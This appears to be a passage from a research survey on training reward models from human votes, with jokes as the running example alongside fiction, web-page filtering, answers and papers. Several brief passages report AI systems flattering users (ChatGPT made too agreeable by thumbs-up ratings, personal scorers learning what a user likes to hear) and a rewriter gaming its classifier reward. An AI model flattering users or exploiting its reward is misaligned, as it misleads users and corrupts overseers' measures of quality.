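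Vote shares require several people to compare the same two texts. Reddit's vote scores can't supply them, because the people who voted on one joke may never have seen the other. The probabilities that Cho and colleagues calculated for SHP from votes are only a rough substitute.

Ordinary comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer a text. Raters can supply some of this information by choosing between, for example, "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers have used these answers to require a larger score gap for strong preferences, to give strong preferences more weight, or to replace the label with a probability such as 95%, but in each case someone has to make up the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues' model instead learns cutoffs on the score gap during training, so that a small gap means "about equal", a larger one "slightly better", and so on. It predicted the strength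 of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

### Predicting a spread

A 60–40 split can mean that everyone finds two jokes about equally good, or that 60% love the first and 40% hate it. A scorer trained on vote shares learns the same gap of 0.41 in both cases. A variance-aware reward model tries to separate them by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each joke:

P(A beats B) = Φ[(mean of A − mean of B) ÷ √(variance of A + variance of B)]

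Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave all the probabilities unchanged. In tests by Fang and colleagues, a model of this kind trained only on comparisons did about as well as an ordinary scorer, and its predicted means and spreads remained strongly correlated.

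They solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels to each text, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1 on the quality scale. If 84% of readers put a joke above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, the fitted normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares for another joke are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so readers disagree more about that joke.

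On one dataset, three versions of this model scored between 79.9% and 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary scorer trained on vote shares. On PPE-P they scored between 61.4% and 63.0%, compared with 60.9% for the ordinary scorer. But Fang and colleagues got the extra labels from an existing reward model or an LLM judge, not from the raters. Some of the improvement may come from those models already being good at judging quality, and the predicted spread may not match how much people disagree. Someone building a joke scorer could ask readers directly whether a joke is acceptable and whether it is great.

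A normal distribution has a single peak, so it is a poor fit for the ratings of a joke that half the audience loves and half hates. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that gives each possible rating its own probability, so it can predict many 1s and many 5s with few ratings in between. The paper also treats a wide distribution as a sign of model uncertainty, so a user can't tell whether readers will disagree about a joke or the model was trained on too few like it.

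### Individual raters and juries

Even an accurate spread of ratings doesn't show who likes which joke. Two jokes might each please half the audience, but these could be the same half or opposite halves. A model has to predict individual people's ratings to distinguish the two cases.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) trained one language model with a separate output for each rater. Each rater has a small final layer, and the rest of the network is shared, so everyone's labels help it learn to represent the text. The paper tested the model on seven yes-or-no tasks about hate speech and emotions. Taking the majority of the predicted labels was at least as accurate as training a model directly on majority labels, and disagreement among the outputs reflected disagreement among the raters. But the model needs a fair number of labels from each rater and has no output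 for new raters.

*Jury Learning*, by Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), lets the user decide whose opinions count. Their model predicts a rater's verdict from the text, the groups the rater belongs to and a profile learned from that rater's past labels. The user sets the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts their verdicts and combines them, then repeats this with other raters to get a stable result. When practitioners tried it on toxic comments, they chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the decisions. Someone choosing jokes for a retirement party could fill the jury mostly with older readers.

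### Scorers for a community or a person

The easiest way to serve a particular community is to train a separate scorer on its votes. With little data, it is better to share most of the scorer between communities. Tikhonov and Ivanov did this by using the same 17 features for every audience and fitting a small regression to learn each audience's weights. The regression penalises large weights to avoid overfitting to a few hundred judgements.

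The same approach works for individuals. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), a personal score is a weighted sum of two shared scores:

personal score = *w*₁ × first shared score + *w*₂ × second shared score

If each joke has two shared scores, one might mainly reflect wordplay and the other dark humour, though training determines what they measure and they may have no such simple meaning. A new user starts with weights for these scores that suit people in general, and the program adjusts them slightly using that person's choices. The program sets the starting weights so that one small adjustment helps as much as possible.

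*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's taste in words instead of learned weights. A language model reads the person's past choices, writes a description of their taste and a weighted list of criteria, and uses both to score new answers. (This is a different group from the one that studied cartoon captions.)

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements a small set of ratings with texts that nobody has rated. A scorer predicts which of these texts a person would like, and its confident predictions are then used to train it as if they were real labels. For this to work, a given score has to mean the same thing for every prompt, which comparisons alone don't guarantee. If the winner and loser score 101 and 100 for one prompt but 1 and 0 for another, the loser for the first prompt looks far better than the winner for the second. Xu and colleagues therefore train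 the scorer to keep the average score of each pair near zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

The table shows how often these scorers predicted which of two texts a person chose, compared with a shared scorer tested on the same data. The Chatbot Arena data comes from votes by the site's visitors, and PRISM is a collection of rated conversations with chatbots.

| Personal scorer | Data | Supplied by each person | Shared scorer | Personal scorer |
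|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 3 comparisons | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRISM | 3 comparisons | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 12 comparisons | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | PRISM | about 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| *One Adapts to Any* | Summaries of Reddit posts | up to 50 comparisons | 67.8% | 69.6% |

The gains range from 1 to 5.5 percentage points. The largest probably overstates the benefit for ordinary users, because that test used people whose choices looked especially personal. Simulated users can also make these methods look better than they are. Xu and colleagues improved accuracy from 89.0% to 95.5% with simulated users, more than twice their gain with real people on Chatbot Arena. They also report a gain of almost six points on Reddit summaries, but their shared scorer was weak there, at 64.3%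 compared with 67.8% in *One Adapts to Any*.

Ratings from people with similar taste can help, but they are a poor substitute for the person's own. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 72.7% to 75.9% by averaging 16 scores based on a person's own history and adding 8 based on people with similar taste. Using only the scores based on similar people gave 66.9% accuracy, slightly below the shared scorer.

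People seem to notice when answers are tailored to their tastes. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons from which a model learned their preferences. They then preferred a personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The study had no answers tailored to someone else as a control, so some of the preference may be for rewritten answers in general.

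*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that needs no ratings. It picks from 64 candidates by comparing them with the person's own writing, such as past reviews. It matched one of the rating-based methods, but the test measured how closely the chosen text resembled the person's own words. That makes sense for drafting a review in someone's style but would be less useful for jokes, since people often laugh at jokes they would never write.

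None of these tests involved jokes. If much of the disagreement about jokes comes from differing tastes, the possible gain is larger than in these results. The possible gain was 13 points in the invented example where taste accounted for 40% of the variance.

### Choosing jokes for a divided audience

Even if a scorer can predict how different readers will react, someone has to decide what counts as the best joke. Suppose five readers belong to two groups, and a scorer predicts these ratings out of 10. A joke pleases a reader if that reader's predicted rating is 6 or more.

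| Joke | Group 1 (three readers) | Group 2 (two readers) | Mean | Readers pleased | Lower group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 9 | 2, 2 | 6.6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 3 | 5.4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| D | 1, 2, 2 | 9, 9 | 4.6 | 2 | 1.7 |

Choosing by the mean gives joke A, which delights Group 1 and annoys everyone in Group 2. Choosing by the number of readers pleased gives B, though nobody loves it. Setting a floor for each group by choosing the joke whose lower group average is highest gives C, which pleases no one. Floors help keep out jokes that a group would hate, but they tend to favour bland ones. A sensible compromise is to reject any joke with a group average below a modest floor, then choose by the mean or by the number pleased. With a floor of 4, both rules choose B.

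A low quantile works much like a floor but doesn't require groups. A filter that ranks jokes by their 10% quantile subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from each joke's mean. A joke with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −0.28, so it ranks below a joke with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 0.16. When Fang and colleagues used their variance-aware model for best-of-*n* selection on 500 prompts, lower quantiles led to better answers on average. Another reward model scored the answers, so the test shows that avoiding uncertain answers can raise average quality, but not that a divided audience would be happier.

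If the site can show two jokes, the best choice is A and D, even though D has the lowest mean, because every reader then gets a joke they rate at 9 or 10. A program can build such a set by starting with the joke that has the highest mean, then repeatedly adding the joke that most raises the average of each reader's highest rating. Here it would pick A and then D, raising that average from 6.6 to 9.4. Adding B instead would raise it only to 7.6. This method requires predictions for separate people or groups, because choosing by mean alone would leave out D. It also assumes that readers can easily skip a joke they don't like.

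### Objections

The most immediate problem is a lack of data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, three older personal scorers were right only 57% to 58% of the time on Chatbot Arena, about nine points worse than the shared scorer. A personal scorer should therefore start from the shared one and move away from it only as ratings accumulate. Small groups have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues divided PRISM users into 50 groups by taste, accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%. A filter that requires a minimum score from each of many small groups may reject jokes because of errors in the least reliable predictions.

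Personal ratings also reveal more than a public vote total does. The jokes someone likes about religion, sex or politics may reveal a lot about their beliefs, and a profile learned from those ratings can still reveal this after the site deletes them. Keeping the profile on the user's device would reduce the risk. So would using a community scorer, which needs no individual histories if the site stores only each community's totals.

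Training a scorer on one person's reactions could also make flattery worse, because the scorer could learn exactly which opinions that person likes to hear. OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up ratings from users in general had already helped make ChatGPT too agreeable. With jokes, the more likely harm is that they become monotonous or keep mocking people the user dislikes. A developer can limit this by using the personal scorer to choose only among jokes that have passed a shared filter, and by sometimes including a joke outside the user's usual taste.

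Someone has to choose the jury, and an operator could try different juries until one approves the jokes the operator wanted to publish. The jurors are also only predictions, so a jury can include six older women without any older woman having read the joke. A poor model may replace older women's individual tastes with a stereotype. But a scorer trained on Reddit votes has a jury too, made up of whoever happened to vote. Publishing the jury's make-up and checking its verdicts with real members of each group would at least let readers challenge the choice.

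## Do the same methods work for other kinds of quality?

A scorer can also learn from readers' votes on stories, answers and news articles, or from scientists' choices of which papers to cite. However, a reader may upvote an explanation without knowing whether it is true, whereas a reader who laughs at a joke has already observed that it is funny.

### Votes, verdicts and picks

The broadest comparison comes from Spangher and colleagues, whose dataset CreativePreferences contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements. It covers humour, fiction, journalism, law and policy, academia, mathematics and computer code. Nobody rated texts for the study. Spangher and colleagues collected decisions that people had already made for their own reasons, and sorted them into three kinds:

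| Signal | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Community votes | Many people, each acting separately | Upvotes on r/Jokes, followers of an online novel, citations of a paper |
| Gatekeepers' verdicts | A person or committee that accepts or rejects each text | A conference accepts a paper, a moderator removes a joke |
| Expert picks | An editor or jury that chooses a few texts from many | A best-paper award, a place on a newspaper's homepage |

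The dataset has 42 prediction tasks, such as telling popular jokes from unpopular ones. The main results come from 28 of them, where Spangher and colleagues could compare three kinds of predictor:

- Programs compute features of a text. One program for stories looks at length, paragraph breaks and whether verbs become denser after the opening third, as a crude measure of plot.
- Rubrics are written criteria, such as whether a joke sets up one reading and then reveals another. A language model scores each text on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a trained model combines these scores with the programs' results.
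- The full model is a scorer like those in earlier sections. It is a small Llama 3 model trained on the texts and their labels, in some versions with the rubric scores added.

The comparison is fair only if the rubrics are good, so Spangher and colleagues used four automatic search methods to find criteria, mostly by having a language model analyse labelled examples. They also estimated how much the undiscovered criteria would add from how often new ones were still turning up, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species.

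They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. This is a form of pairwise accuracy, so guessing again gives 50%. To find the share of the predictable preference that rubrics capture, they divided the rubrics' margin over guessing by the full model's margin. For joke votes this is (72.1 − 50) ÷ (76.0 − 50), or 85%.

| Task | Programs | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Share captured by rubrics |
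|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on r/Jokes | 63.4% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 85% |
| Jokes removed by r/Jokes moderators | 60.3% | 90.4% | 92.3% | 96% |
| Votes on r/WritingPrompts stories | 60.9% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 57% |
| BBC's most-read articles | 67.2% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 86% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 71.1% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 88% |
| Papers accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference | not given | 66.8% | 77.7% | 61% |
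| Citations of papers | 69.5% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 58% |
| Votes on answers about mathematics | 57.5% | 64.0% | 68.8% | 74% |
| Votes on answers about programming | 63.8% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 92% |

Rubrics capture 85% of the preference in the median humour task. This explains why the paper's introduction seems inconsistent about humour, calling it highly articulable but also grouping it with fiction and peer review as fields where rubrics capture only 61% to 85%. Humour is at the top of that range, level with the lower limit for code, mathematics, journalism and law. It differs from the other fields in how little of the preference programs can check, only 30% in the median task. People can describe what makes a joke popular, but it takes a reader or a language model to judge whether a particular joke has those qualities.

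No single criterion predicts quality well. The two strongest for joke votes, how likely people are to share the joke and how well it misdirects the reader, were each right only about 61% of the time. Tikhonov and Ivanov's 17 features also worked as a set.

Spangher and colleagues compared the top quarter of jokes by votes with the bottom quarter, within groups of similar length, format and topic. They dropped the middle half, which makes the pairs easier than random ones. They also left out jokes under 200 characters, so the 85% result may not hold for one-liners like those about the lighthouse.

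Across the fields, rubrics captured the most about expert picks and the least about community votes, and they tended to capture less when more people took part in a decision. Spangher and colleagues see this as a sign of unspoken norms that large groups share. It could also mean that votes reflect more influences unrelated to quality, which a full model can learn but a quality rubric leaves out.

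### Clues that have nothing to do with quality

A scorer with high accuracy may have found a shortcut. Spangher and colleagues describe several that they caught in their own data:

- Finalists in the *New Yorker* caption contest had curly quotation marks and the other captions did not. A classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.6%, which fell to 73% after a first round of cleaning.
- Many low-scoring "stories" on r/WritingPrompts were moderators' notices saying that a submission had been removed.
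- Popular jokes often ended with an edit thanking readers for an award.
- In one set of papers, the rarely cited ones had no abstracts, so a model could reach 98.9% by noticing which entries were short.

They withdrew their patent task altogether, because the models had received an extra document for only one of the two classes.

To find subtler clues, they scrambled the words of each text. If a criterion supposedly about misdirection still separates good jokes from bad after scrambling, it must depend on vocabulary or length. They also checked whether each criterion still worked among texts of the same period, topic or length, and had a language model judge whether it concerned the work itself or the circumstances of its publication. To test these checks, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The checks flagged both criteria that depended on the mark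 and none of the 112 genuine ones.

They deleted some clues from the text and handled others by comparing only texts that shared them. For the rest, they estimated how much of a model's score the clues could predict and subtracted that part. For joke votes, this last correction lowered the text-only version of the full model from 74.7% to 64.1%, well below the rubrics' 72.1%. Across 13 tasks with this test, the full model stayed above the rubrics in only three: story votes (73.7%), citations (77.3%) and whether an agency agreed with a public comment, where the lead was half a percentage point.

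Spangher and colleagues call the other ten results uninformative, because the subtraction also removes real quality. For example, a longer story may also be a better one. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves stories and citations as the only cases with good evidence that rubrics miss something. For jokes, a carefully built rubric might work about as well as a scorer trained on votes.

### Where rubrics fall short

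The difference matters most when a program has to pick one text from a group, as a filter does. Spangher and colleagues tested this on groups in which people had chosen some texts and passed over others. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model picked one of the chosen texts more often than the rubrics did, with a lead of 17 percentage points for citations and 6 for stories. When the two picked different stories, the full model was right about three times for every two times the rubrics were.

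Two people then read texts that the full model had rated much higher than the rubrics had. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name, but a language model can't readily detect them from a description. Novelty is especially difficult to detect because it depends on what else people have written, and a judge that reads one story at a time can't take that into account.

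On machine-written stories, the rubrics gave higher scores for rising tension, payoffs and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. On average, the rubrics' top-scoring story ranked at about the 60th percentile under the full model, and the full model's top-scoring story ranked at about the 70th under the rubrics. Training a generator on rubrics alone might therefore lose some of what readers like. But no human readers judged these stories, so the experiment shows only that the two predictors give different rankings.

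Rubrics written by experts might also capture more than these results suggest, since no editor, comedian or scientist wrote criteria for the study. A stronger judge would probably help less, and Spangher and colleagues estimate a gain of at most about three percentage points.

### Fiction

Users of r/WritingPrompts post story ideas, write stories from them and vote on the stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses these votes to build 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner had to lead by a clear margin and, as in Stanford's SHP data, have been posted after the loser. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until winners were as likely to be shorter as longer. The training stories were all posted before 2023, and the test stories in 2023 or later.

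The best scorer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, chose the more popular story 78% of the time. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it 73% of the time, and small open models 56% to 60%. Newer judges may well have closed the gap. *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of scorers that write critiques, still uses LitBench, testing on all 2,480 pairs in both orders.

Careful pairing improved accuracy more than extra data did. Fein and colleagues trained a smaller model on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, and its accuracy levelled off at 65%. It reached 70% when trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but no correction for length, but it nearly always chose the longer story. The much smaller LitBench set produced a better scorer than either.

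Votes on stories measure how much Reddit readers who like short fiction enjoyed them. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist, wordplay or a clever punchline, so these voters may share some of the tastes of r/Jokes voters. Their votes are weak evidence of whether a novel would hold a reader for 300 pages. The only outside check is to ask other readers. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 online workers to compare the stories the scorer rated highest and lowest. They report that the workers tended to agree with the scorer. This is encouraging because the stories were machine-written, but the best and worst of 64 should be easy to tell apart.

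*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion using a different test, WritingPreferenceBench. It contains 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, including poems, scripts and advertisements. After a filter removed texts with obvious errors, trained annotators rated creativity and style on a four-point scale. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on its order, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too different. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 prompted language models averaged 53.9%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

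The test didn't include any scorers trained on story votes, so the failure is little evidence about them. One of the four reward models was built for mathematics. The results table also lists identical English scores for two of the models in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. The English ratings came from a pool of only four annotators, so the labels may reflect a narrower taste than Reddit's.

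*Beyond Correctness* also reports in its summary that reward models that reason in writing before they choose reach 81.8% accuracy, but that is the best model's score in English. The three models of this type average about 65% across both languages. In LitBench, written reasoning reduced a trained scorer's accuracy from 78% to 72%. It's therefore unclear whether reasoning helps a scorer judge fiction, and anyone building one should test it with and without reasoning.

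### Web pages for training language models

Companies that train language models need to separate useful web pages from junk. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to do this, collecting only pages linked from posts with a score of at least 3. This gave about 45 million links and, after cleaning, about 8 million documents. OpenAI took the score as a sign that users had found a link interesting, educational or funny.

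A threshold of 3 must have excluded many good pages, since about half of Reddit posts get no net upvotes. But the web is so large that losing them does little harm. The bigger limitation was that only pages posted to Reddit had votes. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled the Reddit-linked ones and other trusted sources, such as Wikipedia. The classifier could then score pages that no one had posted to Reddit.

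DCLM, a 2024 project that compares ways of choosing training text, uses a similar classifier. Its examples of good text are high-scoring explanations from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, and a collection of instructions with answers. Its examples of ordinary text are random web pages. The classifier uses only words and short phrases, so it is fast enough to run on billions of pages.

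Page filtering has an independent check that jokes lack. Researchers can train one language model on the selected pages and another on random pages, then test both. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) did this with 1.4-billion-parameter models and 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, scored so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1.

| How the pages were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.250 |
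| Top tenth according to DCLM's classifier | 0.286 |
| Top fifth according to DCLM's classifier | 0.271 |
| Chosen by DataMan, a language model that rates 13 criteria | 0.256 |

A scorer that is excellent for filtering can be a poor choice for training a generator. Yu and Xiong then trained a small language model to rewrite poor pages to make them more useful. When the reward came from DCLM's classifier, the score soon reached its maximum and the rewriter drifted into an academic tone, using words and phrases that the classifier associates with good text. DataMan was much worse at selecting pages but worked better as a reward, together with three others for keeping the original meaning, structure and length. With these rewards, adding rewritten pages raised the average score from 0.286 to about 0.298.

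The check covers only what the tests measure. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt a filter like GPT-3's and applied it to articles from American school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't align with factual reliability or literary acclaim. Reddit users vote for links they find worth sharing, and these can include false stories.

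### Helpful answers

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic trained scorers on its millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on direct comparisons of chatbot answers, which are scarcer. (The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that other editors had undone.) It called the first step preference model pretraining. The pretrained scorers needed fewer human comparisons to learn new tasks, and the benefit was greatest when only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons were available.

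For Stack Exchange, each answer's label was log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 7 votes gets 3, or 4 if accepted. Acceptance is valuable because the asker may have tried the answer, while most voters have only read it.

Even so, neither signal measures truth. On a mathematics site, Spangher and colleagues found that programs checking correctness reached an AUC of at most 55% when predicting which answers askers accepted. Written criteria, such as brevity and an argument without gaps, reached 65% to 66%. Perhaps most answers there are correct, so correctness doesn't distinguish accepted answers from the rest, or perhaps the programs were bad at recognising it. In both cases, a scorer trained on acceptance would learn more about presentation than about truth. However, Wang and colleagues found that scorers trained on more Stack Exchange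 votes got better at recognising correct answers, so the votes must contain some information about correctness.

A program can provide a good outside check on some answers by running suggested code or comparing a numerical result with a known one. But of the 940 program features that Spangher and colleagues used across all fields, only 17 tested anything by running it. All 17 were for proposed code changes, and they could be run on less than 4% of those changes. Nearly all the other features measured surface properties such as length and readability. An answer about a rash or a lease needs an expert to check it, because a program can check even less of it.

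### Research papers

Citations can serve as votes on research papers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Scientific Judge, a language model trained on citations to predict which of two papers had more impact. The model writes its own criteria and reasons through them before choosing. It outperformed strong general-purpose models on the study's own benchmark, and it also generalized to papers from later years, fields missing from its training data and other measures of community interest.

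Those other measures still reflect attention. Researchers cite papers to criticise them, to acknowledge a popular dataset or because everyone else does. In the CreativePreferences data, a model given only titles and abstracts distinguished the most-cited quarter of a conference's papers from the least-cited quarter with an AUC of 88.4% on 478 test papers. Correcting for clues such as currently fashionable vocabulary reduced this to 77.3%. The criteria that predicted citations also agreed only modestly with those that predicted prizes (a rank correlation of 0.47).

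A paper's abstract gives its claims, so a scorer limited to the abstract can't determine whether the experiments were sound. Reviewers who have read the paper know much more. For ICLR, half of a paper's reviewers predicted the final decision with an AUC of 88.1%, compared with 77.7% for the full model. This comparison favors the reviewers because their recommendations help determine the decision. Repeating an experiment or having a computer verify a proof is a stronger check, but replication can take years.

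*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also proposes using community feedback to train a model that suggests research ideas. The scorer is then used as a reward model, and the generator risks overoptimising for its scores. For example, a generator rewarded for predicted citations could learn to propose fashionable projects whether or not they would work.

### When the method carries over

Votes are most useful for qualities that voters can judge by reading, such as whether a story is gripping or an explanation is easy to follow. A scorer trained on cooking votes could pick the clearest of ten recipes for canning beans. But few of the people who upvote such a recipe have tested whether it kills the bacteria that cause botulism, so collecting more votes would not show which recipes are safe.

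The outcome also has to depend mainly on the text. When Spangher and colleagues predicted whether a public comment led a US agency to change a rule, comment length alone gave an AUC of 59.5%, and their best model reached only 63.6%. The decision depended mostly on the rule in question. Similarly, a publisher may reject a good novel because it has just bought one like it.

Researchers also need timestamps and other records to pair texts with similar exposure. A site that publishes only vote totals is much less useful.

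The new texts should resemble those that people voted on. Yu and Xiong's rewriter drifted toward academic writing because of a classifier that had worked very well on pages written by other people.

Where truth or safety matters, a separate check should come before the scorer. A coding assistant can discard every answer that fails its tests, then use a vote-trained scorer to choose the clearest of the rest. If no such check exists, as with most medical and legal questions, an expert has to review the answer the scorer picks. Jokes and stories need neither the check nor the expert, because readers can judge the result.
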